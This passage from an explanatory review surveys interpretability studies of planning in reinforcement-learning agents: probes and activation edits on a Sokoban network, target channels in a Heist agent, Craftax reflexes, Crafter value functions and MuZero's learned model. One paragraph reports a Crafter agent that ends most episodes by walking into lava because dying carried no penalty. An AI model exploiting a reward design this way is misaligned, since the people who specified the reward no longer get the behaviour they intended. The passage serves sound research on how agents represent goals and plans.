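| One square, raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 × 3 squares, network | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 × 3 squares, raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to the input improved the raw-board probes a lot but the network probes very little, so the network seems to store the information about each square at that square. The probe results show that the network represents its own future behaviour, including moves far ahead, but they don't show how it computes these predictions or whether its play depends on them.

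The network seems to store where things will go but not an ordered list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right", at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a layer's entire grid. These probes had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the single-square ones, yet they beat equivalent probes trained on the raw board by only a small margin.

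### How the plan changes between ticks

Decoding every square at once produces a map of arrows, which usually link boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these maps from tick to tick on levels they designed for this. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until they met, and several routes could grow in the same tick.

The maps also changed when a route could not work. In one level, the shortest route for a box led down a corridor, but pushing the box that way would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and the square it needed for the next push. The decoded plan contained this route at first, then replaced it with a longer one within the first few ticks. In other levels, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target. When one of the boxes could reach no other target, the network rerouted the other box.

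These examples are hand-picked, but Bush and colleagues also measured the trend in 1,000 episodes. They made the agent wait for five steps and, after each of the 15 ticks, compared the decoded plan with what the agent later did. The plan became more accurate with each tick, which links the benefit of waiting to the routes in the network's memory.

The team saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and tested each one. The copies in which probes could read the plan well also solved more levels after waiting. The readable plan and the benefit from waiting both developed mostly early in this period. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than a direct intervention.

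### Writing in a different plan

Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether the network uses it. Each probe has a direction in activation space for each answer, such as "right" or "never". Adding that direction to a square's activations should write the answer into the plan at that square. The team designed levels with a short and a long route, where the unaltered agent took the short one. They then wrote "never" along the short route and a single move, such as "right", at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

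Half of the 400 levels offered a choice between two paths for the agent, and the other half offered one between two routes for a box. The table shows the success rates, with random directions of similar size as a control.

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

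The edits work, but random edits also succeed surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets of random directions. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. Another test supports this for the agent's own path, where leaving out the "never" marks reduced success much more than it did for the boxes. Some of the high scores in the first column may therefore come more from blocking the short route than from writing in a long one.

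The most convincing edits made the agent play better. The agent solved none of 200 dead-end corridor levels without waiting, but solved the great majority when it waited. Writing one arrow into the corridor mouth, to indicate that the agent would later step there, enabled it to solve such levels without the wait. The edit supplied the conclusion that the agent would otherwise have needed extra ticks to reach, and the agent acted on it by pushing the near box aside.

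### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of another standard DRC, trained for 2 billion steps, and found that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number per square. Many channels stand for a direction. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, a box will at some point move right from that square.

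Of the 96 channels, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. Eight more mainly mark targets and other objects, eight select the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover the more distant future. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

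To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that groups of channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other 37. It still fell by 41.3 per cent when they used a random 37 of the path channels, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

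The network extends its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that connect neighbouring squares. Suppose a box at square 0 of a straight passage must reach a target at square 6, which takes a push to the right from each of squares 0 to 5. In an idealised version, the network first marks two squares in the "right" channel, square 0 because of the box and square 5 because of the target. A forward kernel then copies each mark one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. The first round adds squares 1 and 4, and the second adds 2 and 3, so the route is complete after two rounds instead of the five it would take to extend it from the box alone.

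Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight until negative activation from a wall, box or target stops it.

The same kernels remove dead ends. When a route runs into a wall, the negative activation there spreads back along the route, just as positive activation spread outwards. This weakens the marks as far back as the last junction, where another direction can take over. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing back from the target went straight up at a junction, turned right at a wall and hit a second wall. The route then faded back to the junction, and the search continued in the correct direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to go through the wall.

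They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. It prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The team attributes the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as choosing between routes. When the channels for two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within a few steps, but when the team removed the connections between the two channels, both stayed active.

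Direct edits to the channels also control behaviour. In 10,000 recorded steps, the team tried to change the agent's next action.

| What the edit used | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Probe for agent movements | 20.7 |
| Channels for the next move | 98.9 to 99.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes did worse because a probe gives weight to any channel that correlates with the plan, including some that don't affect the choice. The agent-movement channels scored lower than the others because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one.

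### Other networks and a chess program

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, in case the first network's solution was unusual. An automatic labelling method found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in these too. Bush and colleagues found readable plans in a DRC with nine layers and a single tick per move. They also found them in a network with no recurrence, whose plans improved from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick, and they have preliminary results from a small Pac-Man game. All of these networks process the board as a grid, which suits plans made of squares. It is still unknown whether a more generic network would learn anything similar in a less regular world.

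A test from October 2026 comes closer to a replication, though it is not independent. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The teams had no access to the web or to the earlier results. Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the teams recovered 8.33 of them on average. They did best on the probe results and worse on interventions, and they missed the finding that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the original may have been in the AI models' training data.

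Chess provides a second case of look-ahead in a network's activations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual tree search. Altering the activations on certain squares that mattered for later moves impaired the choice of the current move unusually badly. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

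This is a shorter horizon than in Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues point out that the chess study did not investigate a wider ability to plan. Unlike the Sokoban network, which had no search to imitate, Leela's network learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves. Its look-ahead could therefore be a compressed imitation of that search, much as MuZero's policy network imitates MuZero's search.

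### A search procedure with a narrow model

The Sokoban network has part of a transition model. Its kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and negative activation at walls rules out impossible moves. An observer can see this in the weights without inferring it from the agent's choices or Q-values. Bush and colleagues speak of an implicit world model.

However, the DRC's model is much narrower than MuZero's. MuZero's search computes a separate hidden state for each sequence of actions it considers, while the DRC represents all its candidate routes on the same grid. The DRC can represent that a box will cross a square, and whether this will happen sooner or later, but nobody has found a complete representation in the network of the board after a given push. The network also can't be given a new kind of goal. A designer can move the targets, but can't use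 the input to specify the order in which to fill them.

The network also compares routes in an unusual way. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving two squares of each unfinished, and the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares of the longer route unfinished, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to choose the route that connects first, with some advantage for routes with stronger activation. In normal play, short routes usually connect first, so this gives sensible results without any calculation of step penalties. An agent that compared expected rewards would have chosen the shorter route both times, since every step carries a penalty of 0.1.

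That makes "heuristic" a fair description of how the network ranks its options. But the network also builds routes piece by piece, drops the ones that hit walls, and then follows what remains. A heuristic in the sense of a stored response, such as "in this kind of corridor, push left", doesn't explain that. If planning means predicting and comparing consequences at the time of acting, the network plans, though only for box-pushing puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They acknowledge that they can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square can change the plan.

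### Would successor features look the same to a probe?

The probe results alone would not exclude successor features. A network with such features could predict, for each square and direction, the expected discounted number of times a box will leave that square in that direction under the network's current policy. With the discount of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used in training, a single push ten steps away would have a value of 0.74, and a push that never happens would have a value of 0. A probe could read "right", "left" or "never" from these numbers almost as easily as from a plan. Such features would also fail the timetable test, because they add up future events without recording which action comes at step 10.

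A version that predicted only which squares the agent will visit, without directions, would do worse. Bush and colleagues tried probes that predict only whether the agent will use a square again, and these were only slightly more accurate than the directional probes. The network therefore encodes the directions, at least for most of the squares the agent will use.

The changes between ticks are harder to reconcile with stored predictions. An agent that has learned never to push a box into a blocked corridor should predict no pushes there, but the network includes that route at first and then removes it while the board stays the same. The network could be computing its successor features gradually, with rough estimates in the early ticks. To do that for a new board, it would have to work out where each step leads and add up the results, which requires a model of the dynamics. The objection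 therefore applies more to an agent that looks up its predictions than to one that calculates them as it acts.

Three other observations count against successor features. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that path activations shrink with distance as discounted rewards would; discounting should reduce the value of a push 30 steps away to 0.40. The activations do fade on boards much larger than those in training, but the team could counteract this by strengthening the kernels. Bush and colleagues decoded routes between boxes and targets even on boards with no agent, where the correct prediction is that no box will ever move. When they wrote a single arrow at the start of a long route, the plan decoded a few moves later followed the rest of that route, whereas editing one entry in a table of predictions would not change the other entries to match.

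However, the network sometimes misses new shortcuts, as one would expect from an agent that relies on old predictions. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route during an episode, the network found a way round in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, it adopted the shortcut in three examples and ignored it in two. Bush and colleagues suggest instead that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. Erasing a completed route just after the wall disappears could test this. If the network then finds the shortcut, it was already able to find it but had stopped searching.

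## Inside agents that collect keys and cross mazes

Heist, a maze game from the Procgen collection, lets researchers study how an agent handles a fixed order of targets, which Sokoban doesn't have. The hardest Heist levels contain a blue, a green and a red key, and the agent must collect them in that order to open the matching locks and reach a gem. For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a student trained a network with PPO to play Heist and examined how it picks its next target.

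The network is feed-forward, so it has no memory and its only input is the current image. That image is enough to follow the order, because it shows which keys are still in the maze. Five convolutional layers process the image as a grid, and fully connected layers turn the result into an action. After about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of new levels, the network played almost perfectly.

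### Blue first, even without locks

In one test, the agent started in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one of the four objects in each arm. It could have walked straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

If each arm is five steps long, the direct route to the gem is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Collecting all three keys first takes 35 steps, which reduces the value to 0.025. A planner with a correct model of the maze would therefore go straight to the gem, but it might collect the keys first if its model is wrong. In training, a key in the maze meant that a lock was still closed, so a model could have learned that the gem is out of reach while any key remains.

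Language models can also collect keys they don't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through small grids written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The layouts differ from those in the Heist test, so the 17 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 93 per cent there. GPT-OSS-20B also had the advantage of a prompt that explained what keys and doors do, while the Heist network had to learn this from play.

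It is also unclear whether the Heist network learned an order or just a preference for blue, since blue always came first. Both are plausible given the results of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which compared over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence. It found that salient features strongly affect what agents pursue in new environments, and that goals learnt early can persist and influence later ones. Training more Heist networks with the colours in a different order would help to separate the two explanations.

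### Shared channels and a movable target

To see how the network represents its target, the Cape Town study swapped the object at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze and kept everything else the same. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. As the agent walked, the average activations for different objects rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later convolutional layers. The network therefore seems to encode the target object in how active a channel is, rather than having a separate channel for each object.

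If so, adding the same number to every activation in a layer should change the target. In the cross-shaped maze, an offset of +4.8 in layer conv4a sent the agent to the green key 94 per cent of the time, and an offset of −5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. The offset changed where the agent went, but the agent could still find its way around.

The student proposes that adding a positive offset early in an episode may make the network respond as though the agent had already collected the blue key. At the start of a level, some channels have strongly negative activations along the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object jump to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode.

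This explains the switch to green, but not why a negative offset leads to the red key. The student suspects a wraparound effect. The explanation fits an earlier layer, conv2a, better, because an offset of +0.30 there sent the agent to the red key 75 per cent of the time. The gem was hardest to select in the later layers. The best result for the gem was 50 per cent, from an offset in the first layer.

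A more precise intervention set the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The maze didn't change, but the agent went to the remaining arm every time. It avoided the edited arms even when the objects had changed places, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to cause this. The study describes the negative values both as marking places to visit and as suppressing later targets. The result fits the first description better, since removing a suppressing signal should have attracted the agent to the edited arms.

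The student also trained linear probes to read the current target and the direction of movement from each layer. The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent, with the layers in the order the network uses them. Chance is roughly 20 to 25 per cent.

| Layer | Direction | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| conv2a | 42.7 | 96.6 |
| conv3a | 63.6 | 99.3 |
| conv4a | 51.7 | 97.6 |
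| fc1 | 62.9 | 87.5 |
| fc2 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| fc3 | 21.1 | 20.4 |

Information about the target is strongest in the middle layers, while information about direction is strongest in fc2, close to the output. The student concludes that the network first selects a target and then computes how to reach it.

The lowest scores are harder to interpret because single channels in conv1a detected some objects with over 90 per cent accuracy. The 20 per cent for the whole layer may mean that the probe was hard to train, not that the information was missing. A probe on the raw image would also be a useful comparison, because the next target depends only on which keys are left. Even 99.3 per cent accuracy may therefore reflect little more than what the image shows.

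The student also tested whether the shared channels mix several separate concepts, using sparse autoencoders. These rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Even with four times as many features as channels, the autoencoders did not produce a separate feature for each object. The same features again took different levels for different objects.

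The study covers one game and one small architecture, and most results come from a single one of 60 saved versions of the network. The pattern of negative regions also appears in other versions, but the roles of individual channels change during training. The student warns that the offsets push activations into states that don't occur in normal play, so they may change the target through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. The zeroing experiment is stronger evidence because zero is within the normal range of activations.

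### What could produce the fixed order

Two of the three claims about world models hold for the Heist network. It represents where the remaining objects are, and it uses this to choose its actions. Neither finding shows that it predicts the results of its actions. A reactive policy can follow the rule "go to the blue key if there is one, otherwise to the green key", and PPO training did not reward learning an exception for mazes without locks.

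Stored successor predictions could produce the same order. Suppose an agent has learned what it will reach if it follows the trained order, and it takes whichever first step has the best prediction. In the cross-shaped maze, starting with a step towards the blue key gets it to the gem after 35 steps. Starting with a step towards the gem takes 37, because under the trained policy the agent would turn round and fetch the blue key first. The predicted values are 0.025 and 0.020, so this agent also goes to the blue key. To find the direct route, it would need a second stored policy for walking past the keys to the gem.

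Changing the reward might not distinguish the successor agent from a reactive one in this maze. If only the green key were rewarded, a first step towards the blue key would be worth 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21 under the trained order, and a first step towards the green key 0.9¹⁷ = 0.17. The successor agent would still go to the blue key, as would a reactive agent that had learned nothing new at the start.

The two-wing test described earlier would work better because the agent can follow the trained order in either wing. If the agent learns beside the left gem that this gem now gives half as much reward, it should switch to the right wing if it uses successor features and keep going left if it is reactive.

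PPO makes this test harder because training next to the gem does not directly push the network to change its action at the doors. A researcher could instead look at the network's value estimates, which in many such networks are a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. If those activations work as successor features, retraining only the weights in that sum on the new reward should also halve the estimate just inside the left door and leave the estimate for the right wing unchanged.

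### A maze with only one goal

The Heist study builds on earlier work with a simpler Procgen game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and the trained network sometimes goes to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined what determines whether the network goes to the corner or to the cheese.

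In 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner fork, three distances measured in each maze predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71.4 per cent accurate. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, one of the three, helped to predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps.

This is modest evidence against planning. Walls affect how far the agent has to walk but not the straight-line distance, and the behavior of a planner or an agent with accurate successor predictions should depend on walking distance. An agent that reacts to cheese nearby in the image would behave as Mini and colleagues observed. Still, the network might be estimating walking distance badly.

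In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels have activations that track the position of the cheese. Replacing these activations with ones recorded in another maze changed the network's preferred action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

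Setting just one of that layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for finding cheese that they didn't identify.

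The Heist study contrasts these dedicated cheese channels with the shared channels in its own network, and suggests that networks with several goals may represent them differently. The maze network had only one kind of object to pursue, which weakens the contrast, because its cheese channels might also have served for keys. In both networks, an edit sets the agent's destination, and the network uses its existing navigation skills to head there.

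### Reflexes in Craftax

Craftax is a much more open game in the style of Minecraft, where the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush, first author of one of the Sokoban studies, trained a transformer with about 5 million weights on Craftax using PPO, then looked for goals inside it. Unlike the Heist network, the transformer has a memory, because it receives recent observations as well as the current one.

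Bush trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which intermediate goal it was pursuing. They were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible action obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. This is a clear negative result for linear goal representations compared with the Sokoban network, where probes on the activations far outperformed probes on the raw board and editing the activations changed the route.

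He then looked for goals in the weights. First, he trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. Next, he found the weights that had changed most and copied only those into the original agent. Finally, he measured how well the modified agent did under the new reward. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to match the fully retrained agent.

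Bush interprets this as evidence for partly retargetable "reflexes". The agent may already have learned to approach cows under certain conditions, and the copied weights strengthen this response. But he found no common component that could be directed at any goal, and no sign of long-term reasoning about goals that could be redirected. He calls the results on goal-related weights inconclusive.

The experiment can't show that those goals were in the original agent, since the extra training could have taught it something new. The penalty on large changes also made it more likely that a few weights would be enough. And the agent could still have a planner that linear probes and a short list of goals failed to find. But separately adjustable reflexes would be of limited use to an agent that needs to reach goals in a new order, because strengthening "approach cows" wouldn't make it build a sword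 first.

### A world model in the value function?

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) reach a more positive conclusion about Crafter, a simpler version of the game. They trained an agent with PPO, and it earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. They argue that the agent's value function contains an implicit world model.

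They change one detail of a recorded state and measure how the estimated value changes. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. If the network has learned this rule, the state with both a diamond and the pickaxe should have the highest value of the four combinations. If it only associates diamonds with reward, adding a diamond should raise the value whether or not the agent has the pickaxe. The last column of the table shows the share of correct results that random values would produce.

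| Test | Correct (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe together are worth most | 95.6 | 25 |
| Iron and stone pickaxe together are worth most | 87.7 | 25 |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.3 | 50 |
| A late-game inventory lowers the value, both early and late in the game | 89.1 | 25 |

In 82 per cent of cases, the network also valued nearby water most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. The result for food was similar.

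These edits show that the value estimate depends on combinations of conditions, which a probe could not show. But a reactive agent needs such combinations too. Having a pickaxe in hand and a diamond ahead reliably precedes a reward, so ordinary value learning can store a high value for that situation, just as it can for being one step from the gem with a key. Naderi and colleagues took the diamond, iron and plant states from the moment just before the agent collected the item, so the network didn't have to predict anything beyond the next action. They acknowledge that the diamond test covers immediate collection, not whether the agent could reach a distant diamond.

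The inventory result is better described as a shortcut. The agent has no memory, so it has no direct record of which achievements it has completed. A full inventory usually means that few achievements are left, so the value falls. When the researchers add items to the inventory at the start of an episode, the value also falls, even though the agent hasn't yet earned the rewards for those items.

This agent also ended 69 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava, usually when it was short of food, water or energy. Lava ended the episode without a penalty, whereas each point of health lost reduced the reward by 0.1. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent recognised that its health was about to decline. But PPO could have produced the habit without foresight, because a starving agent that happened to step into lava avoided further losses. The habit disappeared when the researchers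 added a penalty of 2 for dying.

A PPO agent's value function helps to train the policy but doesn't choose actions during play. Even if it contained a complete world model, that wouldn't show that the agent uses one to decide its moves. The Crafter results, which come from a single training run, are therefore compatible with Bush's reflexes, since an agent can have a value function that encodes a lot about the world and still act on immediate cues. A stronger test would place a diamond ten steps away, block the only path to it, and check whether the value falls. The agent should rarely have met that combination of path and obstacle in training.

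### Subgoals in a new order

Sequence models provide the best evidence so far of a network whose subgoals researchers can rearrange. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. Some tasks used a grid world and others a simulated four-legged robot. The training data included neither rewards nor labels for the experts' goals.

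In the grid world, linear probes could decode which subgoal the expert was heading for, and their predictions became more confident as the expert's moves revealed more about its destination. This makes sense for a network that predicts another agent's behaviour, because the destination helps predict the next action.

To test whether they could also set the subgoal, the team inserted a small controller between two layers. It changes the network's activations e by

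e ← e + U · e,

where U is a matrix learned separately for each subgoal while the network's own weights stay fixed. To give the agent a sequence, they switched on the controllers in the desired order. The agent then completed, at a high rate, sequences that were longer than those in training and combined the subgoals in new orders.

The Heist agent, by contrast, strongly prefers one order, and nobody has yet tried to lead it through a complete new order by switching offsets. The difference probably comes largely from training. Heist has only one order, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues trained on experts performing many different tasks. They also trained each controller on further recordings for its subgoal, while the Heist offset is a single number.

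The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from there all the way to the last layer. The later layers probably turn the subgoal into individual actions, so changing it there comes too late. In the Heist network, the first layer was the best place to steer the agent to the gem, even though the whole-layer probe could read nothing from it.

However, the researchers supplied the correct order by switching on each controller at the right time. The network had to reach one subgoal after another, as a goal-conditioned reactive policy does. In a further experiment, a second network learned to produce and switch the controllers without labels, and reinforcement learning on top of it solved tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary fine-tuning failed. Any foresight about the order could then come from that second network and its training. The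 main network was trained partly to predict the next observation, so it may well contain a model of the dynamics, but the subgoal experiments don't test for one.

### Predicting a few seconds ahead

Other studies have looked for predictions of where an agent will be next. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network with PPO in simulation, then ran it on a wheeled robot in a real building for 262 episodes. The robot moves quickly and responds to commands with a delay, so it has to anticipate its own motion. An agent trained with realistic motion succeeded in 92.5 per cent of real episodes, compared with 10 per cent for one trained as if the robot reached each commanded speed instantly.

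A linear probe on the network's memory predicted the robot's position over the next 20 steps, about six seconds, with an average error of 0.77 metres. The error fell to 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and the action the robot took just before the predicted moment. That action came after the memory state being probed, so the 0.44-metre figure overstates what the memory contained. An error of 0.77 metres is still fairly small for a robot that can travel several metres in six seconds.

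Janny and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a model of the robot's motion and holds short plans. In simulation, changing how quickly the robot responds reduced success almost as much as adding errors to its position sensors did. But a reactive policy tuned to one kind of motion would also fail when the motion changes. And as with the foraging agent, much of the path might be predictable without a plan, here from the robot's current position, speed and goal.

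Wiping the memory every three seconds reduced the real robot's success rate from 100 to 75 per cent, as it forgot which places it had already explored and got stuck. In one episode, people blocked a door and the robot tried several detours. Its value estimate jumped when it gave up on a bad route. The jump could reflect a new plan, or a stored value that depends on what the robot has seen and where it is heading. Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct long-term plans, and they describe a "tunnel vision" in which the robot commits to long routes that a person would quickly reject.

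GPT-OSS-20B shows a similar limit, although it is a very different kind of agent that can write out its reasoning before each move. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict its next ten actions all at once from its activations at the end of either the prompt or its reasoning.

| Actions predicted correctly from the start | Best accuracy (%) | Random guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 (after reasoning) | 25 |
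| 5 | 7.3 (before reasoning) | 0.1 |
| 7 | 3.8 (before reasoning) | 0.006 |

Before reasoning, the probe predicted the first action with 41.5 per cent accuracy. If it had predicted each of five actions equally well and independently, it would have got all five right about 1 per cent of the time. Its actual rate of 7.3 per cent suggests that the activations hold some information about the longer route. But walkers often repeat the same move in an open grid, which could raise the probe's accuracy even if it reads no plan. The model may also keep its plan in the text it writes, which it can look back at when it chooses an action, so the activations at one point need not contain the whole route.

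The probes also recovered a rough map of the grid. Small nonlinear probes identified about 75 per cent of the squares correctly before the model began reasoning, compared with 39 per cent for linear probes in a similar test. The nonlinear probes usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but were poor at identifying walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of its mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map.

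Edits to the activations gave weaker evidence that the model uses this information. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activations at the points where the probes had worked did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when the team replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on the map that the probes found.

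## Inside world models, and the search for successor representations in networks

Like GPT-OSS-20B, an agent built around a world model may represent its surroundings inaccurately. MuZero is designed to search using a dynamics network, so researchers don't need a probe to establish that it does, but the network's predictions may be wrong even if MuZero plays well. Successor representations present a different difficulty, because a network might learn one without being designed to, and researchers have to work out what it would look like before they can search for it.

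### One state, two codes

MuZero's hidden states are usually too large to draw, so de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained agents with a hidden state of only four numbers. The task was MountainCar, where the full state is the car's position and velocity. The representation network preserved most of this two-dimensional space, although no part of the loss required it to. It also distorted the space, placing states close together if the car could get from one to the other quickly.

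The team then followed the same recorded drive in two ways. In one, the representation network encoded every real observation. In the other, it encoded only the first, and the dynamics network predicted all later hidden states from the actions. The two paths ran through different regions of the hidden space. In the corridor, this would mean that encoding an observation of cell 2 produces quite a different vector from predicting the result of a walk to cell 2.

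MuZero's loss allows the codes for real observations and imagined states to differ because it compares only rewards, values and policies, and the prediction network can learn to use both. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong. But the network has to learn to make the same predictions from each code, and a probe trained on real observations may fail on imagined states even if they contain the same information.

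De Vries and colleagues tested how long the imagined states remain useful by varying the number of steps between real observations. All versions still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One version, trained with an extra loss that pulled imagined states towards encoded ones, still solved it with 200 steps between observations, but this result comes from a single run. The extra loss also sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are rare, but did not help in a pole-balancing task with frequent rewards.

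### Pictures of imagined games

Guei and colleagues used their decoder to turn MuZero's imagined states back into images. In Go and Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), the boards stayed clear for a few imagined moves but were blurry after 20. In Atari games, the decoder did worst on small moving objects. It could not show the ball in Breakout even when the hidden state came directly from the real screen. The hidden state may still have contained the ball, because leaving out a few pixels adds little to the decoder's error.

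The search also reached positions that cannot occur. In Gomoku, it included moves onto occupied points and moves after one player had won. The decoded boards became blurry in these positions, but the predicted values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so these branches did little harm.

MuZero also tolerates errors because it scores a move by the average value of the imagined states that follow it. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single values. In Pong, the errors were consistently in one direction, so averaging did not reduce them, but they stayed within a narrow range. If every move is overrated by the same amount, the agent still picks the best one.

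This protection has limits. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but thousands of simulations per move made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors eventually degraded the search. They trained their agents with the decoder, so an ordinary MuZero agent's hidden states may contain less detail.

### Plans the agent has rarely tried

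To improve on its current policy, a planner needs accurate predictions for behaviour that differs from that policy. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model provides them, using 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted with the total that the sequence earned.

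Even for MuZero's own policy, the errors were close to zero only for short sequences and rose steadily with length up to ten steps, or five in Breakout, which is as far as training had unrolled the model. By this measure, the model was not fully value equivalent for the policy that had collected its data.

The team then ranked all sequences of a fixed length by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the policies the same agents adopted later. A deeper search doesn't help an agent find a better policy if its model wrongly predicts that the policy will do badly.

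To isolate the model's contribution to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, and ran the search with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator. Guided search beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

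The policy network therefore saves computing time and also keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate. This could be a handicap when goals arrive in a new order, which often requires action sequences that the old policy rarely produced. Suppose a corridor agent has nearly always gone right and now needs the left-hand key. Its policy network steers the search away from the left, and if the search goes there anyway, the model's predictions are likely to be poor. He and colleagues did not test ordered goals.

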